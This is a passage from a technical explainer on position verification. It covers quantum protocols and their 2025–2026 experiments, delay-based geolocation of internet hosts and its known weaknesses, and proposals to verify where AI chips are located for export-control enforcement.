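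Andreas Bluhm, Matthias Christandl and Florian Speelman proved a limit that applies to every possible attack. As Behera and Goyal describe it, for a randomly chosen f, cheats with fewer than about n/2 qubits on each side fail each round with at least some fixed probability, however much computing power they have. Repeating the round then makes their overall chance of success negligible. A better attack could reduce the number of qubits needed from exponential to something closer to n/2, but not below that.

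A random function has no short formula, though, so the prover has to look up its value in a table with 2²ⁿ entries, one for each possible pair of x and y. The honest prover's memory therefore grows exponentially with n, while the proved limit on the cheats grows only in proportion to n. Ordinary memory is enough for the table, and it is much easier to provide than entanglement.

*Efficient Multi-basis Quantum Position Verification Secure against Generalized Adversaries* (Kon, Primaatmaja and colleagues, 2026) identifies three hidden assumptions in an existing proof for a version that tolerates lost photons. The proof assumed that cheats use only a restricted kind of quantum operation, that they do not share unlimited random numbers, and that their chance of reporting a lost photon does not depend on x and y. Physics does not force cheats to meet any of these conditions. Kon and colleagues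 remove all three assumptions, but the protocol then tolerates much less loss.

### Lost photons and slow fibre

Optical fibre absorbs photons, and detectors miss some of those that arrive. The verifiers must therefore allow a prover to report that it received nothing, and the cheats can exploit this. They guess a basis, measure the photon immediately and share the result. If the guess is wrong, they both report a lost photon. With two equally likely bases, they answer half the rounds and make no mistakes. The verifiers must reject any prover that answers only half the time, so an honest prover can lose at most half its photons.

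Using m bases reduces the required fraction to about 1/m, because cheaters guess correctly less often. In the protocol of Kon, Primaatmaja and colleagues, the verifier still prepares only six states, while a prover further away can measure in more bases.

*Loss-Tolerant Quantum Position Verification for Metropolitan Area Networks* (Kon, Bigagli and colleagues, 2026) reverses the direction of the photon. The prover creates a pair of entangled photons, keeps one and sends the other to a verifier. The verifier registers whether its photon has arrived, and does so before any information about the basis could have reached it. Cheats therefore cannot make losses in the fibre depend on the basis, and the verifiers can discard rounds in which the fibre loses the photon. Only losses in the prover's own equipment count against it.

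The slow speed of light in glass causes a different problem. The prover has to store its photon until the challenges arrive, and they must not arrive too early. For a fibre of length d in which light travels at speed v, the storage time includes

d(1/v − 1/c).

For 12 kilometres of glass fibre, the delay is 20 microseconds. The simplest way to store a photon for that long is to send it around another 4 kilometres of fibre, but this loses some of the photons that count. Radio links or hollow fibre would reduce the delay, since signals travel through air at almost c.

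Slow links for the timed challenges and answers also make the position less precise. In one experiment described below, each verifier was about 980 metres from the prover. Ordinary fibre would have added 3.3 microseconds to each round trip and about 980 metres to the stretch of road where the prover could be. The photon can travel more slowly, because in many of these protocols it can be sent early and only the ordinary messages need precise timing.

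### Experiments in 2025 and 2026

*Towards experimental demonstration of quantum position verification using true single photons* (2025) describes a partial demonstration. Kon and colleagues say it has no proof of security against cheaters who share entanglement. Three fuller experiments followed, and each assumed a different limit on what cheaters could do.

In *Quantum Position Verification with Remote Untrusted Devices*, Kavuri, Zhang and colleagues (2026) placed two verifiers 195.1 metres apart with the prover between them. One verifier and the prover measured entangled photons and checked their results with a Bell test, which can reveal entanglement from the results alone. The verifiers therefore did not have to trust the photon source or the quantum measuring equipment, though they still had to trust their clocks, random-number generators and ordinary computers.

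Each verifier sent one random bit per trial, and the prover chose its measurement according to whether the two bits were equal. The system ran about 250,000 trials per second. Of 232 two-minute tests, 224 succeeded, as did 102 of 103 four-minute tests that allowed for cheaters with a little entanglement. In both cases, cheaters within the assumed limits had at most a 2⁻⁶⁴ chance of passing.

Ordinary protocols can also confine cheats to a region, but that region contains both verifiers and everything between them. The quantum test located the prover within a volume 4.53 times smaller than an ordinary protocol with the same delays could guarantee.

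The limit on the cheats' entanglement was very strict, however, at an average of 0.000008 per trial on a scale where a Bell pair counts as 1. The experiment's source produced 0.002, or 250 times the limit. Kavuri and colleagues acknowledge that cheats with two pairs like those from the source could break this version. Longer challenges would raise the limit, but slowly. With 229 bits from each verifier and six times as many trials, the cheats would need at least one three-level quantum particle per trial.

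Fan-Yuan, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Relativistic Position Verification with Coherent States*, used the protocol in which f chooses the basis, with two verifiers about 2 kilometres apart. Each verifier sent 20 bits per round through hollow fibre. Looking up the basis in a table of 2⁴⁰ bits, about a trillion, took the prover 117 nanoseconds. The prover's total delay was at most 247.8 nanoseconds, which limited its position to a 74.3-metre stretch. All five tests of ten million rounds succeeded, each taking about five seconds at two million rounds per second.

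The photons came from very weak laser pulses, which are easier to make than single photons but sometimes contain two or more. Cheats could keep one and forward another. Fan-Yuan and colleagues assume that cheats win every round with extra photons, about one round in ten, and set the pass mark accordingly.

They calculate that an attack would need at least ten million perfect Bell pairs per second, over a hundred times what current equipment can distribute. That is only five pairs per round. To force attackers to use one more pair per round, the verifiers would have to add four challenge bits, which would make the prover's table 16 times larger. Attackers with a better source of entanglement could exceed the present limit without any new idea.

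Kon, Bigagli and colleagues tested their protocol with a prover about 60 metres away, using commercial equipment and standard fibre. The prover answered 19.96% of the rounds that counted, just above the required 19.86%. The team collected 260,000 such rounds in 22 minutes, enough to reduce a cheat's chance of passing to 1%.

That figure assumes that the cheats attack every round in the same way. Protection against cheats that vary their strategy would take about 500 million rounds, or 29 days at the same rate, and faster switches at the verifier. The proof also assumes a limit on how often the cheats can evaluate f. In the experiment, f had only 256 possible inputs, so a cheat could easily have evaluated it on all of them. Kon and colleagues propose using challenges of 128 or 256 bits and a standard hash function instead. The protocol would then be secure only if the cheats had no efficient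 attack on the hash function during the test.

| Experiment | Separation | Rate and duration | Assumed limit on the cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kavuri and colleagues | Verifiers 195 m apart | 250,000 trials per second for 2 or 4 minutes | No prior entanglement, or very little |
| Fan-Yuan and colleagues | Verifiers 2 km apart | 2 million rounds per second for 5 seconds | Fewer than 10 million perfect Bell pairs per second |
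| Kon and colleagues | Prover about 60 m away | 200,000 rounds per second, 22 minutes of data | Same attack in every round; few evaluations of f |

None of these systems yet works across a city. Kon and colleagues estimate that lost photons would limit the equipment of Kavuri and colleagues to 6.0 kilometres and that of Fan-Yuan and colleagues to 11.3. Kon and colleagues calculate that their own protocol could work over more than 100 kilometres with better fibre and detectors, but they have not tested it at that distance.

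### A challenge at an unknown time

Behera and Goyal designed a protocol that makes cheaters use up entanglement while the honest parties wait. It extends the returning protocol by hiding when the request will come.

1. The verifiers send the prover a random BB84 state, which it stores.
2. They secretly choose a random time within, say, the next second, and one of the two verifiers.
3. At that time, the chosen verifier asks for the qubit and the prover returns it immediately.
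4. The verifier checks the qubit and its arrival time.

Suppose the cheat at 100 metres has the qubit. If the verifier at 0 asks for it, that cheat can answer. If the other verifier asks, the cheat on the other side needs the qubit, because news of the request would take too long to reach 100 metres. So whenever a request is possible, the cheat with the qubit must check for one from its own side and, if there is none, teleport the qubit to the other cheat. Each teleportation uses a Bell pair, even though nearly all these moments pass without a request.

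The proof shows that other strategies also use up entanglement. In an equivalent version of the protocol, the verifiers keep a qubit O that forms a Bell pair with the one they send. Let A be everything the cheats hold on the left and B everything they hold on the right, and let E measure the entanglement between two sides, with a Bell pair counting as 1. Suppose the cheats are perfect, and the left side could return the qubit at time 1 and the right side at time 2.

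- At time 1, O is fully entangled with A. It then has no connection with B, so counting O as part of the left side adds nothing: E₁(OA:B) = E₁(A:B).
- Ordinary messages cannot create entanglement, so E₂(OA:B) ≤ E₁(OA:B).
- At time 2, O is fully entangled with B, which adds one unit: E₂(OA:B) ≥ E₂(A:B) + 1.

Together these give E₂(A:B) ≤ E₁(A:B) − 1, so the cheats have lost at least one Bell pair's worth of entanglement. Most of the paper's proof extends this argument to cheats that sometimes fail, or that destroy the qubit on one side to help the other.

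If time is continuous, a second contains infinitely many moments at which the request could come. Cheats would then exhaust any finite supply of entanglement, and Behera and Goyal prove that their chance of success is negligible however large that supply is. This is consistent with the general attack of Buhrman and colleagues, which assumes a finite number of possible messages and times. But nobody can build the continuous version, because no verifier can choose and act on an exact real number, and physics limits how fast a system with a given energy can change.

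The version for real clocks divides each round into s time slots. The prover stores R qubits, and in each of m rounds a verifier asks for one of them in a random slot and then replaces it. For any whole number k below m, cheats that pass the whole test with probability at least νᵏ, where ν = 1 − 10⁻⁷, must have quantum memory for more than

⌊m/k⌋ · R · (0.18(s − 2.5) − 1)

qubits, where ⌊m/k⌋ is m/k rounded down and s is at least 9. For a fixed k, this grows roughly in proportion to s·R·m. The honest parties exchange only R + 2m qubits, and this number does not depend on s. A more precise clock allows more slots, so it increases the memory that cheats need without giving the prover more qubits to handle.

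The constant ν makes the guarantee much weaker in practice. To limit the cheats to a one-in-a-million chance, k must satisfy νᵏ = 10⁻⁶, so

k = ln(10⁶)/10⁻⁷ ≈ 138 million.

The test needs more than k rounds. With one-second rounds it would take over four years, and the honest parties would exchange about 276 million qubits. The number of rounds is probably this large because of the proof more than the protocol. If cheats without entanglement could do no better than guess, with a 3/4 chance of passing each round, 49 rounds would be enough. A tighter proof could greatly reduce the number, but until somebody finds one, this theorem gives no useful guarantee for a short test.

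The number of slots also depends on how much faster a cheat can respond than the honest prover, because each slot has to be longer than any head start the cheat gains this way. Behera and Goyal mention a clock based on light that oscillates about 10¹⁵ times a second, but if the verifiers allowed 250 nanoseconds for the head start, about the delay in Fan-Yuan's experiment, a second would contain only four million slots. With just over 138 million rounds and R = 1, cheats would need memory for about 720,000 qubits, far fewer than the honest parties exchange. The prover would have to store around 400 qubits at a time before the cheats needed memory for more qubits than the honest parties exchange. Rounds of one millisecond would shorten the test to about 38 hours but leave only 4,000 slots in each round.

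The prover must also keep its qubits intact until the request comes and return every one correctly, because the published protocol tolerates no loss or error. A photon stored for one millisecond in a loop of fibre would travel 200 kilometres. Even in the low-loss fibre that Fan-Yuan and colleagues used, only about one photon in 700 would survive.

Finally, the theorem applies only to cheats that exchange ordinary messages during the test. They can begin with any shared quantum state and can return qubits to the verifiers, but they can't send qubits to each other. This covers the teleportation attacks, but the restriction is odd, since a cheat that can send a qubit 100 metres to a verifier could presumably send one as far to its accomplice. If a quantum link supplied the cheats with new Bell pairs as fast as the slots used them up, they could reuse the same memory throughout the test, and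 the bound on their memory would no longer protect the verifiers.

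## Locating a machine by network delay

Radio signals and single photons can locate a prover to within metres, but they need special equipment near it. Any machine on the internet can answer a timed message from a landmark in another city, and researchers have been locating machines this way for over twenty years. The messages pass through cables and switching equipment that the verifier does not control, so the results are accurate only to tens or hundreds of kilometres. The prover's processing time matters less at this scale. A millisecond is far too long for a door lock but often acceptable for telling one country from another.

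### From delays to a region

*Constraint-Based Geolocation of Internet Hosts* (Gueye, Ziviani and colleagues, 2004) describes a method that many later systems build on. Several landmarks each ping the target machine, which means sending a short message that asks for an immediate echo, and time the reply. Each round-trip time is converted into a maximum distance, which becomes the radius of a circle around the landmark. If none of these distances is too short, the target must be in the region where all the circles overlap. The centre of that region is the best guess for the target's location.

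A landmark can convert a round-trip time into a distance by halving it and multiplying by a speed. Halving is safe even if the message goes out by one route and returns by another, because neither route can be shorter than the straight line, but it is less precise when one direction is much slower. Three landmarks with synchronised clocks can recover some of this precision by sending one another signed timestamps through the target and using the faster direction for each pair. The result is then only an estimate, and it can make the target look closer than it is. In one worked example, the calculation gives 3.5 milliseconds for a link whose faster direction takes 4.

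Gueye and colleagues wanted smaller circles than the speed of light in fibre allows, so they had the landmarks measure the network first. Each landmark pings all the others, whose positions it knows, and plots round-trip time against distance. It then draws the straight line that lies as close as possible to the points without going above any of them,

T = b + mg,

where g is the distance, m is the time per kilometre and b is a fixed delay. The landmark converts a new reply into a distance with g = (T − b)/m. Suppose b is 5 milliseconds and m is 0.015 milliseconds per kilometre. A reply that takes 20 milliseconds then gives a maximum distance of 1,000 kilometres, whereas the speed of light in fibre gives 2,000.

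Subtracting b is risky for the same reason as subtracting a card's processing time. If the target has a faster connection than the landmarks had when they pinged each other, it can be farther away than the maximum distance calculated from the line.

The method worked well when nobody was trying to hide the target's location. Gueye and colleagues used 42 machines in Western Europe and 95 in the United States, treating each in turn as the target and the rest of its group as landmarks. The median error was 22 kilometres in Europe and 95 kilometres in the United States. The region contained the target every time, but it was often large. In the United States, about 80% of the regions were smaller than 100,000 square kilometres, an area slightly larger than Portugal. Students at Stanford replicated Gueye and colleagues' results in 2018.

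### Slow and crooked paths

Over long routes, delay can be a poor guide to distance. IAPS reports an average round trip of about 356 milliseconds between Seoul and Shanghai, and about 349 between Seoul and Bratislava, which is about nine times as far from Seoul. A straight glass fibre would carry a message from Seoul to Shanghai and back in about 9 milliseconds. At the speed of light in fibre, a round trip of 356 milliseconds allows a distance of up to 35,600 kilometres. No two places on Earth are more than about 20,000 kilometres apart, so a reply that slow does not rule out any location on Earth.

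Internet companies exchange traffic only where they have the equipment and agreements to do so, which can send messages on long detours. IAPS describes a possible route from Moscow to a server in New York by way of St Petersburg, Stockholm, Munich, Stockholm again and Helsinki. The route is 11,050 kilometres long, although Moscow and New York are only about 7,500 kilometres apart. Messages also wait in queues behind other traffic. Queueing delays vary, so landmarks usually send several pings and keep the shortest time, but this does not remove the delay from a detour that every message takes.

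Nearby landmarks are much more useful than distant ones. *Selection of Landmarks for Efficient Active Geolocation* (Cho, Weinberg and colleagues, 2024) cites a finding that one-way delays above 30 milliseconds probably depend mainly on factors other than distance. It also cites work in which a few landmarks near the target were enough to locate it to within tens of kilometres.

### One reply, four distances

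The maximum distance calculated from a reply's delay depends on the signal speed that the verifier assumes. In an example from IAPS, a Japanese company has a chip in Tokyo, and the nearest landmark is in Osaka, about 400 kilometres away. The measured one-way time between data centres in the two cities averages 4.665 milliseconds, or 9.33 milliseconds for the round trip. If the signal travelled at the speed of light in fibre, 200,000 kilometres per second, the chip is at most 933 kilometres from Osaka and cannot be in Shanghai, which is about 1,360 kilometres away. If the verifier instead assumes the speed of light in a vacuum, the limit is about 1,399 kilometres, which includes Shanghai.

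Speeds measured from real internet traffic give even smaller circles. Cho and colleagues divided distance by travel time for every pair of 780 landmarks and used the fastest result, 153 kilometres per millisecond, as their speed limit. In 2006, Ethan Katz-Bassett and colleagues estimated 133 kilometres per millisecond.

| Assumed speed | Kilometres per millisecond | Maximum distance from Osaka | What could beat it |
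|---|---|---|---|
| Light in a vacuum | 300 | 1,399 km | Nothing |
| Light in glass fibre | 200 | 933 km | Radio, lasers through air or space, hollow fibre |
| Fastest path between landmarks, 2022 | 153 | 714 km | A fairly straight private glass fibre |
| Internet estimate, 2006 | 133 | 620 km | A good ordinary connection today |

Only the first row gives a hard bound. The last two rows show that a calibrated bound can go out of date without anyone cheating. Cho and colleagues presume that the higher speed reflects improvements to the internet since 2006. If a landmark still used the 2006 figure, a machine 700 kilometres away with a connection as fast as the best they measured would appear to be within 610 kilometres.

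For a chip in Shanghai to pass as the one in Tokyo, its signal would have to reach Osaka at an average of about 97% of c. A signal through a perfectly straight glass fibre would take 6.8 milliseconds each way, which is too slow. At the full speed of light, it would take 4.54 milliseconds, leaving about an eighth of a millisecond for all other delays, or enough for a detour of less than 40 kilometres. Such a link across the East China Sea would be very difficult to build, but it is physically possible.

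The fibre-speed circle also has less margin than the Shanghai example suggests. The corner where China meets Russia and North Korea is only about 960 kilometres from Osaka, less than 30 kilometres outside the circle. The circle is based on a rounded speed of 200,000 kilometres per second. Cho and colleagues give a refractive index of 1.45 to 1.55 for the glass, depending on the wavelength. At 1.45, light travels about 207,000 kilometres per second and the circle grows to about 965 kilometres, just enough to reach China. Part of North Korea is inside even the smaller circle. IAPS considers it extremely unlikely that a chip there could answer Osaka in under 5 milliseconds, because the country has so few connections to the internet, though more could be added.

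The hard bound often fails to clear machines that are where their owners say they are. After some trials with real ping times, IAPS suggested that this might happen in more than half of cases. In the Tokyo example, a verifier using the speed of light in a vacuum can rule out Shanghai only if the round trip takes less than 9.07 milliseconds. It takes 9.33 milliseconds, so the chip narrowly fails.

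A closer landmark would solve this. Tokyo is about 1,760 kilometres from Shanghai, so a landmark in Tokyo could allow a round trip of 11.7 milliseconds and still rule out Shanghai, even for a signal travelling at the speed of light in a vacuum. A chip in Tokyo should easily answer in that time. The choice between hard and calibrated bounds therefore depends partly on how many landmarks one is willing to pay for.

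### Curves fitted to measurements

A verifier with few landmarks can clear more honest machines by fitting a curve to measured delays. *BFT-PoLoc* (Sheng, Sevani and colleagues, 2024) describes a system, developed at the company Witness Chain, in which each landmark times many machines at known places and plots distance against delay. The landmark then draws a curve along the upper edge of the points, without letting the curve fall as delay increases. In the paper's data, replies that took about 30 milliseconds came from machines between 400 and 1,500 kilometres away. The curve therefore gives a maximum distance of about 1,500 kilometres for that delay, compared with 3,000 at the speed of light in fibre and 4,500 in a vacuum.

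The choice of calibration machines affects the result. Sheng and colleagues first used only machines within 2,000 kilometres of a landmark, for which the longest delay was about 65 milliseconds. A curve fitted to these could never give a distance above 2,000 kilometres, even though some machines further away also responded within 65 milliseconds. A cheat could have exploited this, so the researchers added all the more distant machines that responded within that time, including machines 3,500 kilometres away.

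The system then works out how far the target could be from its claimed place. Let a be the distance from a landmark to the claimed place, and D the maximum distance that the landmark's curve gives for the measured delay. In a direction at angle α from the line that runs from the landmark through the claimed place, the target can be at most

R = √(D² − a² sin²α) − a cos α

from where it claims to be. If a is 300 kilometres and D is 500, the target could be 200 kilometres beyond the claimed place, or 800 kilometres away in the opposite direction, on the far side of the landmark. Other landmarks reduce these distances. The system takes the smallest R in each direction, and then the largest of those results over all directions, which Sheng and colleagues call the uncertainty.

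The paper proves that a dishonest machine's distance from its claimed location cannot exceed this uncertainty. But the proof assumes that an honest landmark's curve never gives too short a distance, and the only evidence for that is the calibration data.

The basic curve covers every calibration point. When some landmarks' reported positions may be falsified, the system discards the points with the highest ratio of distance to delay. If 20% of the positions might be false, for example, it discards the top 20% of points. This can also remove accurate measurements of unusually fast connections, so Sheng and colleagues multiply the resulting curve by a correction factor, such as 1.2. In a later memo, IAPS proposes a curve that lies above about 95% of the observed points.

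Leaving out 5% of points means that one in 20 of the ordinary connections in the data was faster than the curve allows. A cheat can look for such a connection or build a faster one. Tests on randomly chosen machines can show how often an honest machine will fail the check, but not how often a cheat will pass.

### Accuracy and the number of landmarks

Sheng and colleagues tested their system on 450 machines in the United States. With 450 landmarks, the uncertainty was below 1,000 kilometres for about 95% of the machines. This share fell to about 85% when they converted the same delays to distances with the straight line of Gueye and colleagues, and to 67% when they used the speed of light in fibre. A verifier that used fibre speed and required an uncertainty below 1,000 kilometres would therefore have rejected a third of the honest machines. Using the speed of light in a vacuum would have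 made every circle 50% wider, so the verifier would have rejected more.

They also had 206 machines in Mexico, Canada, Puerto Rico and Cuba falsely report that they were in the mainland United States. Rejecting every machine with an uncertainty above 1,000 kilometres caught all the false reports, but also rejected about 5% of machines that reported their location truthfully. Raising the limit to 1,500 kilometres reduced these wrongful rejections to 2% but let through one false report in ten. The 206 machines used their ordinary connections, with no specially fast link to the United States.

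| System | Region | Landmarks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gueye and colleagues | Western Europe | 41 | Median error of 22 km |
| Gueye and colleagues | United States | 94 | Median error of 95 km |
| Sheng and colleagues | United States | 22 | Uncertainty below 100 km for 20% of machines, below 1,000 km for 80% |
| Sheng and colleagues | United States | 37 | Below 100 km for 25%, below 1,000 km for 85% |
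| Sheng and colleagues | United States | 450 | Below 100 km for 45%, below 1,000 km for 95% |

The two kinds of result are not directly comparable. An error is the distance between the best guess and the machine's true location, and it can be small even when the timing would allow the machine to be hundreds of kilometres away. The uncertainty is the greatest distance the timing allows, so it is the better measure when somebody may be lying.

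A verifier usually needs only a fraction of the available landmarks. Cho and colleagues checked the locations of 559 commercial VPN servers, whose operators sometimes exaggerate how many countries they cover. Using 14 landmarks chosen at random from the pool of 780 led to the same verdict as using the whole pool for 90% of the servers, but matching 97.5% took about 180. By starting with 100 random landmarks and adding others in different places and networks, they matched every verdict with about 250 landmarks, or 32% of the pool.

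In many of these systems, the landmarks belong to strangers. Anyone can add a computer to a blockchain's network, and some networks pay people to run machines in particular places, which gives those people a reason to lie about where their machines are. Roeschlin, Markakis and colleagues note in a 2026 paper that several blockchains lack geographic diversity, partly because machines benefit from being close to one another.

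In *VerLoc* (Kohls and Diaz, 2022), the machines in a network time one another instead of relying on trusted landmarks. The system picks the pairs at random, so a dishonest machine cannot arrange to be timed only by its accomplices. The design tolerates up to 20% malicious machines. According to the memo from IAPS, VerLoc's median error was below 100 kilometres with 80 landmarks in Europe.

Sheng and colleagues also allow for dishonest landmarks by ignoring a set share of the smallest distances in each direction. This makes the results less precise. With 450 landmarks, allowing for 2% of them to be dishonest raised the share of honest machines that failed the 1,000-kilometre limit from 5% to about 12%. Any such allowance assumes a limit on how many machines the adversary controls, and the speed of light does not prevent the adversary from adding more.

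A verifier's own landmarks can also be compromised. IAPS cites a 2021 experiment in which an adversary who controlled a third of the landmarks moved a machine's apparent position by about 700 kilometres.

### Paying for a faster path

A calibrated bound assumes that the target's connection is not much better than those of the machines used for calibration. Gondree and Peterson stated this assumption in 2013, in a passage that IAPS quotes. Their method for locating data assumes that remote sites do not share a private network "of significantly better quality than the Internet". They acknowledged that companies renting out dark fibre could undermine this assumption.

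Dark fibre is unused cable that is already in the ground. A customer who leases a strand attaches equipment to both ends and sends only its own traffic, which therefore meets no queues and takes few detours. If a landmark converts delay to distance at 153 kilometres per millisecond, a machine 900 kilometres away on a fairly straight strand can appear to be within about 690 kilometres. The replies are also consistently fast, so the estimated region is small and the false position looks precise.

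The assumption is economic because anyone with enough money can make it false. IAPS estimates that one strand of dark fibre costs between $100 and $1,500 per mile per month, or about $7,800 to $117,000 per month for a line from Kaliningrad, Russia, to Gdańsk, Poland. Timed replies are tiny, so the same strand could serve thousands of chips. IAPS adds that many likely adversaries already have dark fibre and would pay almost nothing extra.

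Radio can beat a bound that uses the full speed of light in glass, although dark fibre cannot. Share traders already send prices between Chicago and New York through chains of microwave towers. Hollow fibre would also be fast enough. Cho and colleagues wrote in 2024 that it was not yet usable over long distances, but engineers may overcome this limitation. A link at close to c could make a machine 1,390 kilometres away appear to be within 933 kilometres.

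IAPS points out that switching between fibre and radio or laser equipment takes time, and that network records might reveal an unusual route. These difficulties make cheating harder and more likely to be detected.

### Accepting only fast answers

An adversary can also cheat by slowing its replies, which needs no special cable. In *Dude, where's that IP?* (2010), Gill, Ganjali and colleagues simulated machines that delayed their replies to some landmarks to shift the verifier's best guess of their location. When the forged location was less than 1,000 kilometres from the true one, the verifier missed the deception 74% of the time, even though it discarded results that placed the machine in an unusually large region.

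The attack works because the verifier treats a slow answer as evidence that the machine is far from that landmark. IAPS suggests a hard time limit instead. Suppose that the nearest restricted place is at distance r from a landmark, and that v is the fastest speed the verifier thinks possible. The verifier clears the machine only if

T < 2r/v.

A machine passes only if it answers quickly enough, so adding delay can never help it pass. This is true for any assumed signal speed v, but the rule protects against faster links only if v is c, the speed of light.

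By default, Cho and colleagues' test of VPN servers accepts an operator's claim, rejecting it only if some reply is too fast for the claimed country. This suits a survey of companies that exaggerate, but a server could always pass by delaying all its replies enough. When the owner has a strong motive to hide a machine, the verifier should clear it only if at least one reply is fast enough to show that the machine is where the owner claims.

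An honest machine can repeat the test as often as it likes under this rule. The verifier needs only the fastest reply, and because queues vary, one ping in 20 may get through quickly. Repeating the test does not help a distant cheat, because at v = c every genuine reply is too slow. The freshness and identity premises still apply, and an ordinary ping does not satisfy the identity premise because it carries no signature.

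The time limit becomes very short near a border. Gdańsk and Kaliningrad are about 100 kilometres apart, so a landmark in Gdańsk could allow only 0.67 milliseconds at the speed of light in a vacuum, or 1 millisecond at fibre speed. A chip that took a millisecond to sign its reply would fail even if it were next to the landmark.

### One address in two places

Fast replies can also show that two machines are using the same address. Suppose that a landmark in London and another in Tokyo ping one internet address at the same time, and each gets an answer within 10 milliseconds. Even if the signals travelled at the speed of light in a vacuum, each answer must have come from within 1,500 kilometres of the landmark that received it. The cities are about 9,600 kilometres apart, so no single machine could have given both answers.

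In general, a single machine's distances to two landmarks must add up to at least L, the distance between them. If the round-trip times are T₁ and T₂, and

T₁ + T₂ < 2L/c,

then at least two machines answered. This inference works well with hard bounds, because the landmarks can be so far apart that even slow internet connections leave a clear gap between the circles.

Circles that do not overlap often have an innocent explanation. Large internet services deliberately give the same address to machines in many cities, and the network sends each user's messages to one of them, usually nearby. Network researchers detect this arrangement, called anycast, by looking for such circles. Each circle must contain a different machine, so counting them gives the minimum number of machines that share the address. Two machines in the same city would usually count as one.

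If circles drawn from calibrated bounds do not overlap, there may be two machines, or one machine with a faster connection than the calibration allowed for. Gueye and colleagues give no location in such cases. If the circles are instead drawn using the speed of light in a vacuum, a fast connection cannot be the explanation, but a faulty clock, a dishonest landmark or a predictable challenge still could be.

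If both replies carry valid signatures from the same key, the test shows that the key was in use in two places, so a verifier could use it to catch an owner who had copied the key. The owner can avoid this by letting only one copy answer, or by delaying one copy's replies until the circles overlap.

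## Locating AI chips

An ordinary ping can show that some machine is nearby, but not which one. The owner of an AI chip may have a strong reason to let another machine answer for it, because the United States has restricted exports of the most advanced chips to China since 2022. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 of these chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors and journalists have exposed more than ten smuggling schemes, but the true number of smuggled chips is very uncertain because researchers can only model how many went through undiscovered schemes.

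### Signed replies

In 2024, Asher Brass and Onni Aarne of IAPS proposed that AI chips identify themselves cryptographically when they reply to landmarks. Typically, a chip's designer would store a private key in the hardware before selling the chip, and enter the matching public key in a register. A landmark would send the chip a fresh challenge, time the signed reply and calculate how far away the key could have been.

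Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, already builds keys into some of its data-centre chips for signing statements about their identity or state, called attestations. Brass and Aarne think new software would probably be enough to add location checks, and estimate that a basic system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a survey of ways to check compliance with future treaties, also rates the method as highly feasible but puts it two to four years away.

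Brass and Aarne compared timed replies with two more familiar ways of locating a device.

| Method | How it works | Typical precision |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite positioning, such as GPS | The chip works out its own position from satellite signals and reports it | 3 to 100 m |
| Nearby networks | The chip reports which mobile masts or Wi-Fi routers it can detect | 50 to 500 m |
| Timed replies | Landmarks time the chip's signed replies | 10 to 1,000 km |

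Timed replies are by far the least precise of these methods, but also the hardest to fake. The other two rely on signals that an adversary can imitate without facing any physical limit, and about $200 of equipment is enough to fake GPS. Satellite signals may also fail to reach a chip inside a data centre.

### Ruling out a country and finding a chip

Regulators might want to find a chip that could be anywhere, for example to discover a cluster large enough to train an advanced AI model. Brass and Aarne call this the general geolocation problem and say that parts of it are still unsolved. Enforcing export controls may only require showing that a chip is not in a forbidden country. Brass and Aarne consider this narrower test worth adding to chips as soon as possible.

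Suppose a company says that its chip is in Singapore, and officials want to know that it is not in mainland China, which is about 2,200 kilometres away at its nearest point. A single landmark in Singapore can show this with one signed reply from the chip, if the reply arrives in less than about 14.7 milliseconds, the time light in a vacuum would take to travel to mainland China and back. A chip in Singapore should normally be able to reply that quickly.

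If the reply takes 5 milliseconds, the key was within 750 kilometres of the landmark. That area includes Peninsular Malaysia, so a chip whose export licence names a data centre in Singapore could move to Malaysia and still pass.

To locate the chip more precisely, the verifier would need several landmarks near the chip, and deliberate delays could mislead the verifier. In the narrower test, the owner gains nothing by delaying. An honest owner also has a reason to cooperate, but a smuggler does not.

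CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, recommends the narrower test, with chip designers providing software that owners can use to prove a chip is not in China. Brass and Aarne likewise describe their proposal as a way for owners to make claims that others can check, and say it would not allow invasive monitoring without the owner's participation.

Near a border, or where landmarks are sparse, regulators may still have to fall back on a calibrated bound, and a chip on a fast private link could be farther away than that bound allows.

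### From the key to the customer

A fast, valid reply shows that a chip's key was near the landmark. Export officials usually also want to know about the chip itself and the people using it, which requires other evidence.

| Claim | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| The key answered from nearby | The speed of light, a fresh challenge, a sound landmark and a signature that nobody can forge |
| The key is in the chip | Hardware that keeps the key secret from the chip's owner |
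| The computing happens in that chip | Records of the chip's work that the owner cannot falsify |
| The permitted customer is using it | Contracts, account records and checks on who is logging in |

The speed of light supports only the claim in the first row. Tee and Happel (2026) point out in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that people with physical access to a chip may be able to extract its keys from the hardware. The distance bound would still hold for the key, but the identity premise would be false. The chip's owner may have the most to gain from extracting the keys, as with provers who lend out their secrets.

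O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, regard protection against tampering as essential for any control built into AI hardware. The attackers they consider include governments, which have ample money, equipment and time. A chip's resistance to them depends on its engineering, and a new method of attack could weaken that resistance without warning.

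Valid replies show a regulator where the signing keys are, but not what the chips are computing, even if the keys have never left the chips. Signing a reply takes very little work, so a chip can answer a landmark's challenge while it is otherwise idle, or while it is running part of a calculation shared with chips elsewhere, over links that the landmark cannot detect.

A chip's user can be far away from it. At a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, Senator Tim Scott cited reports that Chinese developers were remotely using advanced American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). A chip in Singapore that serves a customer in China can answer every challenge correctly and on time. The distance adds a few hundredths of a second to each of the customer's messages, which hardly matters when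 training an AI model takes weeks.

Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* makes a similar objection. A chip in a Singapore server has the same location whether it runs ordinary cloud services for an American company or belongs to a cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. The US Commerce Department's separate rules on remote access require cloud companies to find out who their customers are, which landmarks cannot do.

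Better hardware could eventually support more of these claims. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers a secure processor that would accompany each AI chip and enforce rules about its use. Such a processor could easily run a location check that others could trust. But if it could enforce the rules anywhere, regulators would have much less need to know where the chip was.

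### Fingerprints instead of keys

Tee and Happel propose identifying a chip by its physical peculiarities instead of by a stored key. Manufacturing leaves small differences between chips, so no two are exactly alike. A program can measure some of these differences on an ordinary graphics processing unit (GPU), the type of chip that does most AI computing.

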